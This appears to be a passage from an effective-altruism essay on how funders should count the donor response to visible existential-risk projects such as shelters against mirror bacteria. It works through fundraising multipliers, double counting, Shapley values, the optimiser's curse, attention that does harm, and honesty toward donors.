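The true ceiling may be higher for three reasons. Giving What We Can warns that its figure is an average of past results, so the next dollar spent on fundraising may bring in less. The $7 also covers effective charities of all kinds. If only a tenth of it went to existential risk, raising $100 million for that field would cost $143 million, which is more than the amount raised, so the ceiling would no longer matter. And a fundraiser may be unable to reach the foundation that a working bunker would impress, in which case fundraising could not replace the win and the ceiling would not apply.

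The evaluation also shows that a net figure can be much smaller than the gross one. The average pledger will give about $100,000 over a lifetime, but Giving What We Can credits itself with only about $15,000 of that. According to its *Our impact*, the reduction allows for delay, the effectiveness of the chosen charities, and what people would have given anyway. If the same reduction applied to donations after a win, a net response of $100 million would require about $670 million in announced gifts.

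#### Workers

Labour needs a separate estimate because people could spend their time on other work, and no market price reflects the effect of that time on existential risk. As abrahamrowe concedes, using a conventional foundation's money for a mildly useful project may not be worthwhile if the project occupies people who would otherwise do something better.

Counting recruits also exaggerates their effect when jobs are scarce. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines seven qualified people applying for one post. Whoever gets it may do a lot of good, but any one of them could withdraw and the work would still get done.

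Suppose a win attracts 40 engineers, and 30 of them take posts that equally good applicants would have filled. The other ten do work that nobody would otherwise have done, and each lowers existential risk by 0.001 bp a year for five years. Together they lower it by 0.05 bp. If four of the ten left jobs where they were lowering the risk just as much, the total falls to 0.03 bp.

### Wins that lead to more wins

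These checks treat the response as something that happens once. One writer on LessWrong has argued that a project matters most when it contributes to a process that keeps growing. The writer imagines a wall that needs 70 million bricks and a team that spends six months making 100,000. If somebody uses those bricks to build kilns that make far more, the team may have done something very important. If somebody else starts a school that trains a thousand teams of brickmakers, the wall depends on the school, and the first team's bricks hardly matter. If neither happens, the wall doesn't get built. The writer applied this to a popular video about AI, which was valuable if it started a wave of further coverage and almost irrelevant if it only slightly changed the minds of 100,000 people.

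Such a process makes R larger in the formula. If every dollar that follows a win brings in another g dollars, and g is less than 1, the total is R / (1 − g). A first response of $100 million becomes $125 million if g is 0.2 and $500 million if g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, the money keeps growing until the donors run out.

The argument is a good reason to ask what a win will lead to, but it dismisses ordinary contributions too quickly. Suppose other people will make anything up to 140 million bricks, with every total equally likely. An extra 100,000 bricks then have a 1 in 1,400 chance of completing the wall, which may be well worth six months' work if the wall is very valuable. The writer thinks such a narrow finish is very unlikely, because a school that works will far overshoot the target and one that fails will fall far short. This may be true of bricks, but it may not hold in other cases.

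A high g is also a strong claim about donors. They tend to respond less to each further win, so if the process starts with g at 0.8, g will probably fall. If the process would have started anyway, the win deserves credit only for starting it sooner. The writer makes a similar point about growth that looks certain to succeed without help.

### Counting the same effect twice

The fifth premise was that the estimate of a project's expected utility leaves out the response. The easiest way to ensure this is to estimate D as if nobody outside the project would ever hear of it, and to count everything else in R. This doesn't work for a campaign such as the warning about mirror life, which could achieve nothing in secret, so the funder of such a campaign has to decide whose reactions belong in D and whose in R.

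The same effect can also appear under several names. A grant application might list credibility, new funding and growth of the field as separate benefits, although credibility matters only because it brings funding, and the funding makes the field grow. If new donations pay the salaries of new engineers, the value of the money already includes the engineers' work, so a funder who adds the engineers separately counts their work twice. Double counting can also happen across projects. If the first shelter gets credit for the donations that its successor attracts, a funder adding up the whole programme should not credit them to the successor as well.

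#### Three claims to one donation

Double counting is harder to avoid when several organisations each make their own estimates. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compared effective altruism to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups estimated deaths from different diseases and sometimes counted the same death two or three times.

Suppose a donor gives $1 million only because a shelter passed its test and a fundraiser told her about it. The shelter team, the fundraiser and the donor can each truthfully say that the donation would not have happened without them, so their claims add up to $3 million. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that this is not a paradox. Each party is right about what would have happened without it, but that is a different question from how much all three achieved together, which was $1 million.

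The mistake can still cost money. If the test cost $600,000 and the fundraiser also spent $600,000, each appears to gain $400,000 if credited with the full $1 million raised, but together they cost $1.2 million. A foundation that pays for both should compare doing both with doing neither. If the test is already over, though, its cost can't be recovered, and the fundraiser is right to spend $600,000 to raise $1 million.

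### Sharing the credit

Some people would solve the problem by dividing the credit so that the shares add up to the total. The usual method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. To calculate it, one imagines the parties joining a project one at a time, notes how much each adds when it joins, and averages each party's additions over all possible orders.

The bunker example involves two parties, its builders and a foundation that moves $100 million after hearing of it. The builders alone would lower existential risk by 0.13 bp. The foundation alone would leave its money in the slightly worse work and lower the risk by 0.08 bp. With both, the bunker lowers the risk by 0.13 bp and the foundation's money lowers it by 0.10 bp in its new use, for a total of 0.23 bp.

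| | Adds if first | Adds if second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 0.13 bp | 0.15 bp | 0.14 bp |
| Foundation | 0.08 bp | 0.10 bp | 0.09 bp |
| Total | | | 0.23 bp |

The entries for joining second are the counterfactual effects, meaning what the world would lose without each party. They add up to 0.25 bp because both include the 0.02 bp gained by moving the money. The Shapley value gives each party half of that gain.

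Sempere favours Shapley values because they always add up to the total value produced, treat equal contributors equally, and do not reward anyone for waiting to join last. He also argues that they lead to better choices. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Together they could pay for project P, which produces 15 units of good, or each could pay for a separate project that produces 10. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual effect of 15, which looks better than 10, but the world gets 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value of giving to P is 7.5 each, so people who maximise their Shapley values choose the separate projects.

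#### Objections to Shapley values

If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards P, Alice should complete it. That produces 15 units, whereas her separate project would produce 10 and waste Bob's money. Yet if she simply compared Shapley values, 7.5 against 10, she would choose the separate project. A commenter who raised this case, following an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, suggested treating anyone whose decision is already fixed as part of the background. Another replied that large funders' decisions are rarely fixed for long, because each adjusts next year's grants to what the others did this year. That is a reason to negotiate with large funders, but Alice should still complete P.

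In a further example, a donor has $5,000. One charity could use it to save three lives, but another donor is 99.9 per cent certain to pay if she does not. A second charity could use it to save one life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation credits her with half of the three lives, or 1.5, so she chooses the first charity. In expectation, her donation saves only 0.003 extra lives, when she could have saved one by giving to the second charity.

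Shapley values also depend on who counts as a party. In Sempere's example, an organisation spends $100,000 on reminders that lead another 500,000 people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government is counted as one party, the organisation's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the same government is counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The calculation also requires guessing what each possible group of parties would have achieved alone, and the number of groups doubles with each extra party, exceeding a million with 20.

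A more basic objection is that Shapley values are unnecessary for choosing projects. They add up to the total value, so anyone who wants to maximise their sum can estimate the total directly. A critic put this to a forum author, who conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing projects but added that "just model counterfactuals better" gives separate organisations no guidance on how to cooperate.

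A funder choosing what to pay for should probably use V, and funders who can plan together should calculate it for their joint plan. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit afterwards, for instance when comparing track records, though a simple convention may be enough even then. For example, Giving What We Can advises itself and its partners to attribute $10,000 of value to recruiting each new 10 per cent pledger, less than the $15,000 it estimates for the pledge as a whole.

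### What a basis point should cost

A total in basis points helps a funder only if she knows how much she should be willing to pay for each one. A researcher studied this question for SoGive, a group that analyses charities, and published the work in July 2026, a few years after doing it. The researcher fully recommended two of ten methods: estimating intermediate outputs, such as research of a given quality, and setting thresholds that show whether a project is clearly worth funding or clearly not.

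The researcher said "maybe" to estimating the fall in existential risk directly and to asking several people how much they value one project relative to another. The researcher would use expert intuition only in moderation, and advised against scoring projects on a checklist, because a project with twice the score need not be twice as good. The researcher considered randomised trials impossible, since nobody can run the world twice, and Shapley values "even more impossible", because they would need many more alternative worlds. As a substitute, the researcher suggested reducing an estimate roughly in proportion to the number of people or steps a project depends on.

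The researcher worked out three thresholds.

| Basis of the threshold | Median cost per basis point | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The field spends all its money and removes all existential risk | $4.2 million | Fund anything cheaper enthusiastically |
| Technical research on AI safety | $27 million | Fund anything cheaper |
| A worldwide emergency programme removes an otherwise certain catastrophe | $3.2 billion | Do not fund anything dearer |

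The AI figure is especially uncertain. The researcher estimated between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, counting only the good the AI safety community has done, although the community's net effect may have been harmful. The thresholds also change as funding grows, so a success that attracted a billionaire to AI safety would raise the cost of the next basis point.

At 0.338 bp per $1 billion, the bunker costs about $3.0 billion per basis point, just inside the outer limit. A signalling value of 0.02 bp lowers this to $2.6 billion, and 0.10 bp lowers it to $1.7 billion. Both are still far above the $27 million for AI research.

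The new donors might give to that research themselves. At $27 million per basis point, $100 million from outside the field would then lower existential risk by 3.7 bp, nearly 30 times the bunker's direct value. But the $398 million spent on the bunker would have bought about 15 bp of the same research. To match that, the bunker would have to bring in about $394 million, almost exactly what it cost. A project with so little direct value has to be justified by the money it raises, and going by Giving What We Can's figures, other fundraising campaigns seem to raise money much more cheaply.

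This calculation assumes the superforecasters' estimate of the biological risk. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times higher would expect the bunker to lower it by 13 bp, at a cost of about $30 million per bp, which is close to the threshold for AI research before counting any signalling value. Learning which estimate is closer to the truth would help far more in deciding whether to build the bunker than a better forecast of the donors' response would.

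## How counting visibility can distort choices

A funder's estimate of a project's value is incomplete if it omits signalling value, but including it can lead her to choose worse projects. Teams that know she rewards visible success have a reason to pursue it and to exaggerate how many donors it will bring. These problems would remain even if donors responded to success as strongly as advocates of counting signalling value hope.

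### Working for the test

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An air test is a fair measure of a shelter team's progress as long as the team is trying to keep people alive. If the team's funding depends on the test, it has a reason to perfect the filters and neglect everything else.

In the earlier illustration, shelters against mirror bacteria lowered existential risk by 0.5 basis points (bp), with a 50 per cent chance of clean air and a 10 per cent chance that the inhabitants could survive on their food and eventually come out. Suppose the team has time to raise the chance of clean air to 90 per cent or the chance of surviving on the food to 30 per cent, but not both. The shelters would then lower existential risk by 0.9 bp if the team worked on the air, or by 1.5 bp if it worked on the food. A team that needs something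 to show donors will probably choose the air, because testing a filter takes less time than testing the food by having people live in a sealed room for a year.

Oliver Habryka thought something similar had happened in AI safety. His organisation, Lightcone, had run a Berkeley office for people working on existential risk, and he and his colleague Ben Pace explained its closure in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka believed that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. Researchers then had strong opinions about a paper's side effects and paid less attention to whether it helped anyone align an AI system. This is one insider's impression, and he allowed that some of his unhappiness might come from watching his social circle become more professional.

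#### Hits-based giving

Some funders resist the pull towards safe successes. In hits-based giving, a funder accepts that many grants will fail because it expects a few very large successes to make up for them. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats two imaginary grants of $1 million as equally promising. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing.

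Now suppose the funder adds a bonus, worth another 100 deaths prevented, for any success that outsiders can see. The certain grant rises to 600, but the long shot rises only to 510, because it has a 10 per cent chance of earning the bonus. To keep the two grants equal, the funder would have to give the larger success a bonus ten times as big. Giving every success the same bonus therefore favours safe projects, even if the funder began with no preference for them.

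Coefficient Giving supports its approach with historical examples, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution. These examples are less convincing than they look, because Coefficient Giving picked them knowing how they had turned out, and they do not show how many similar projects failed. It does admit to disappointments of its own. For example, its grants for gene drives, a genetic technology for fighting malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved any lives.

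Its argument about neglected projects is stronger. An idea with good evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal probably has funders already. A project that is easy to show off is therefore more likely to be one somebody else would have paid for, so the funder's own money makes less difference.

A funder can hardly do without results she can check. Coefficient Giving tries to fund only projects with clear goals and "legible outputs", and it looks for teams with strong track records. But a legible output need not be a success, since a team can document a failed filter as clearly as a working one. A funder can therefore require teams to show what they did without paying them more when the work succeeds.

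### The optimiser's curse

Signalling value is often the least certain part of a project's expected utility, because it is unclear both how donors will react and what their money will achieve. The people best placed to estimate it are often raising money for the project, which biases their estimates. Even an unbiased estimate can mislead a funder when it is this uncertain.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. This is because the option picked tends to be one whose estimate was too high.

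For example, a funder can pay for either a study or a shelter. The study will lower existential risk by 1 bp, and nobody outside the project will hear of it. The shelter will lower the risk by 0.8 bp directly and 0.1 bp through the donors it attracts, for a total of 0.9 bp. The funder knows the direct values but has to estimate the shelter's signalling value, and her estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 bp too high or too low.

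| | Estimate too high | Estimate too low |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated signalling value of the shelter | 0.5 bp | −0.3 bp |
| Estimated total for the shelter | 1.3 bp | 0.5 bp |
| Funder's choice | Shelter | Study |
| What she expects | 1.3 bp | 1.0 bp |
| What she gets | 0.9 bp | 1.0 bp |

If she ignored signalling value, she would always choose the study and get 1 bp. When she includes it, she chooses the shelter half the time, so she expects 1.15 bp on average but gets 0.95. The low estimates do not offset the high ones, because she chooses the shelter only when its estimate is high.

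The problem grows with the number of visible projects. With three such shelters and independent errors, the chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1 − (1/2)<sup>3</sup>, or seven in eight. The funder would then pass over the study, although it is the best of the four projects.

Ignoring signalling value can also be a mistake. If the donors' response were really worth 0.3 bp, the shelter would be the better project, at 1.1 bp. Even with the same errors, the funder would choose it half the time and get 1.05 bp on average, compared with 1 bp if she left signalling out. Whether a noisy estimate helps or hurts depends on how large the real effects are compared with the errors.

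In Smith and Winkler's example, a person estimates the value of three options, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good, the one she picks is worth 0.85 less than she estimated, on average. If each option is better than the next by 1, she picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the average shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007). If the gaps are 3, she picks the best one 98 per cent of the time and the average shortfall is 0.07.

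#### When some options are harder to estimate

The optimizer's curse is worse when some options are much harder to estimate than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 15 well-understood projects and 15 speculative ones. The true effects of both kinds averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-understood projects and 200 for the speculative ones.

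An evaluator who chose the project with the highest estimate picked a speculative one 93 per cent of the time, and was usually wrong to do so. Always picking the well-understood project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cited a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on the same problem, and worried that it affects comparisons between research on AI safety and giving poor people cash. The problem could also affect a choice between a project whose value is mostly direct and one whose value depends on impressing donors.

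Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have guessed beforehand:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

The weight α depends on how the errors compare with the real differences between projects:

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, α is 0.8 for the well-understood projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high as a well-understood one to rank equally. With this correction, the evaluator chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time.

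The funder choosing between the study and the shelter can do the same. Suppose that signalling values for projects like the shelter average 0.1 bp and have a standard deviation of 0.2 bp. Her errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 bp, so α is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. Her estimate of 0.5 bp then shrinks to

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 bp

The shelter's total falls to 0.98 bp, and she correctly chooses the study. An estimate of 0.7 bp would shrink to 0.22 bp and bring the shelter's total to 1.02 bp, just enough to make her choose the shelter instead.

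Nobody knows either spread for work on existential risk. As titotal warns, a correction built on guesses adds its own errors and might make matters worse. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, according to titotal, but it multiplies the measured benefit of treating children for worms by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

#### Who makes the estimate

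Shrinking an estimate reduces the effect of random errors, but a team that always exaggerates will still have an advantage over one that does not. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* illustrates why one should ask who produced a figure. It cites a survey of several hundred people in AI safety, over 60 per cent of whom named a specific fieldbuilding project (an effort to bring people into the field) as one of the most important factors in their choice of path.

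Coefficient Giving, which ran the survey, is the largest funder of AI safety work, including such projects, and it also funds 80,000 Hours. The figure may well be accurate, but the survey covered only people who had ended up in the field.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, urges more people to recruit and train others for AI safety. The grantmaker admits to having no rigorous way to compare this with direct work, which can also attract people by providing evidence that a field has important work to do. If a grantmaker at the largest funder relies on intuition here, a small team's estimate of how many people its success will attract deserves a heavy discount.

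### Attention that does harm

So far the calculation has counted people who respond to a success by working to reduce existential risk or funding that work, but the news can also reach people who make the danger worse. The longest-running dispute of this kind on the EA Forum and LessWrong is about whether warnings of AI risk helped create the leading AI laboratories.

There is fairly good evidence of Eliezer Yudkowsky's influence. He was one of the first people to warn that very capable AI could be dangerous. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel in 2010. Alton's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky played a role in introducing them to their first funder, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

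Habryka believed that people concerned about AI risk had played a "pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have preferred a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain. He thought that talking about the danger had made people more excited about building powerful AI and had brought it closer. This worried him enough that he doubted whether he should keep helping the field grow.

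Other forum users replied that somebody else would have founded similar companies within a few years, probably with less concern for safety. They also argued that anyone who blames the warnings for the creation of the laboratories should credit the warnings with the movement to make AI safe. When heads of AI companies acknowledge the danger in public, for instance, campaigners find it much easier to get a hearing. A commenter on *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best it had ever made.

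The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with Habryka about the influence but disagreed about whether it was bad. In *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), he argued that nobody would take a real interest in AI safety without progress in AI. He also predicted that talk of doom would give national security officials more power over AI, and doubted that the people issuing the warnings would like the result.

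One forum user defended training programmes with invented figures. In the example, 10,000 researchers are making AI more capable, 1,000 are making it safer, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The number of capability researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven, which the user considered a clear improvement.

Whether the programme is worthwhile depends on the value of time. If dangerous AI requires 100,000 researcher-years of capability work, the programme makes it arrive in about 9.5 years instead of 10. Safety researchers will have done about 14,300 researcher-years of work by then instead of 10,000, but governments will have almost six months less to prepare. The calculation also treats all recruits as equal, but a recruit who founds a laboratory may matter more than all the others.

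Both sides are guessing what would have happened without the warnings. Yudkowsky's introductions show that he influenced particular people, but not that powerful AI would otherwise have come much later. The defenders also cannot show that the alternative founders would have been more reckless. A funder should therefore allow for a negative signalling value in any field where people who hear of the work could use it to build something dangerous. News of a working shelter carries much less of this risk than news of a new way to train AI systems.

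### Complacency and moral hazard

A success may also make people complacent, because they believe somebody has solved the problem. It may create moral hazard too, where people take less care to avoid a danger because they are protected from its consequences.

In a forum discussion, one critic of refuges argued that rich people who can buy a way out have less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone else. The critic wanted funders to pay for safety measures that protect the whole public rather than for private refuges.

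The mirror-bacteria example shows how little carelessness it would take to cancel the benefit. On those figures, the chance of a catastrophe was 1 per cent, and the shelters would save humanity in 0.5 per cent of such catastrophes. If people's confidence in the shelters raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 1.005 per cent, existential risk would be

0.01005 × 0.995 ≈ 0.01

That is what it was before anyone built a shelter. But a small change in the other direction would be just as valuable. If seeing families buy shelters persuaded a government to restrict mirror-life research, and this lowered the chance of a catastrophe to 0.995 per cent, the project's value would roughly double. The person who proposed the shelters hoped for this kind of effect.

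Living in an inflatable room for a year would also be much worse than ordinary life, so even a billionaire with a place in one has strong reasons to want prevention. The objection applies more strongly to a bunker whose owners expect to live well in it, and to any shelter whose owners overestimate their chances.

There is little direct evidence either way. After DART's success, NASA approved full development of NEO Surveyor and European governments approved Ramses, so official interest in planetary defence did not collapse. But nobody knows whether governments would have done more if the test had failed. Coefficient Giving found that support for pandemic preparedness faded after covid, and most of the funding advocates had proposed never came. Interest in a danger can fade while the danger remains, so a decline after a success would not prove that the success caused it.

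In AI, Habryka worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which forum users had listed among the field's achievements. He thought it could remove the visible signs that a system was unsafe while the system was still weak, so that people would take the problem less seriously. A team can reduce this danger by saying what remains unsolved when it announces a success, although a more modest announcement will probably raise less money.

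### Honesty towards donors

Suppose the funder thought the study would do more to reduce existential risk directly, but chose the shelter for its effect on donors. She then tells them she chose it because it lowers existential risk more than anything else she could have funded. Everything she says about the filters may be true, but the donors have a false belief about why she picked the project.

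The false belief can change what they give. The hypothetical newcomer had a credence of 0.2 that the work was tractable, and would give $10 million if it reached 0.5. She thought a success was 60 per cent likely if the work was tractable and 10 per cent likely if it was not, so a success raised her credence to 0.6. If the funder has secretly picked a project with a 40 per cent chance of succeeding even if the work is intractable, the newcomer's credence should rise only to

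0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

A donor gives $10 million, but she would have given nothing if she had known how the funder made its choices. The funder can mislead donors about how much its results prove even if it reports every result, including the failures.

The reply is that choosing a project people can understand is not dishonest. Many donors want to be able to check what their money has done, and a funder can say openly that she chose the shelter partly for that reason. She can test herself by asking whether the donors would still give if they read her notes on the decision. She loses nothing by telling them if they would, but if they would not, some of the signalling value she counted depended on misleading them.

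Habryka thought this problem went well beyond individual projects. He believed people could often tell when research existed mainly to impress, and that they felt deceived. He also saw the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as broadly consistent with the wider movement's attitude to honesty. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker judged the movement more favourably, counting the actions of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a substantial harm but considering the movement's overall effect very positive. Both could agree that a funder who misleads donors puts other people's reputations at risk as well as her own, and that her estimate of signalling value is unlikely to include the risk to others.

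### Rules that would limit the damage

A funder who wants to count signalling value could adopt a rule to stop it from dominating her decisions. The table applies four such rules to the study and the shelter, assuming she overestimates the shelter's signalling value at 0.5 bp.

| Rule | Result | What the funder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report direct and signalling value separately | Study: 1.0 and 0 bp; shelter: 0.8 and 0.5 bp | A single ranking |
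| Use signalling value only to break ties | Study wins, 1.0 to 0.8 bp | Any large signalling effect that is real |
| Cap signalling value at 20 per cent of direct value | Study wins, 1.0 to 0.96 bp | Most of the value of projects that work mainly through others |
| Have outsiders estimate signalling value | Depends on their estimate | Time, money and some inside knowledge |

Separate reporting is the most honest option, because donors can see how much of a project's appeal depends on them. It also makes double counting easier to spot. But the funder still has to choose, and if she adds the two figures in her head, the optimiser's curse will affect her as much as before.

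Using signalling value only to break ties is less strict than it sounds, because two estimates of direct value are almost never identical and the funder has to decide how close counts as a tie. Her preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose she treats any gap of up to 0.1 bp as a tie, and three projects have direct values of 1.00, 0.92 and 0.84 bp and signalling values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 bp. The 0.92 project beats the 1.00 project on signalling, and the 0.84 project beats the 0.92 project in the same way. But the 1.00 project beats the 0.84 project on direct value, because the gap is too wide to be a tie. She can avoid the cycle by comparing every project only with the one that has the highest direct value, in which case she picks the 0.92 project.

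A cap limits the harm from a wild estimate while still giving signalling value some weight. However, it treats a careful estimate above the limit the same as a reckless one. A campaign with a direct value of 0.5 bp and a well-documented response worth 2 bp would score only 0.6 bp and lose to the study. If teams learn about the cap, they may all claim the maximum, which would turn it into a flat 20 per cent bonus. The funder should also leave negative signalling values uncapped, since a limit on them would hide the harm that attention can do.

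Outsiders have less reason to exaggerate if their next contract does not depend on pleasing the team, but they still make honest mistakes. A single outsider with errors of 0.4 bp in either direction would lead the funder to choose the shelter half the time, just as her own estimate did. If she averages the estimates of two independent outsiders, she chooses wrongly only when both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Two consultants who rely on the same survey are not independent, so the second adds much less.

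Outsiders would also make better predictions if somebody checked them. Coefficient Giving has its grant investigators forecast the odds that a grant will succeed, and tracks how the forecasts turn out. A funder could ask for similar forecasts of how much money donors will announce within a year of a success or a failure. She could score those forecasts, although she would still have to guess how much the donors would have given anyway.
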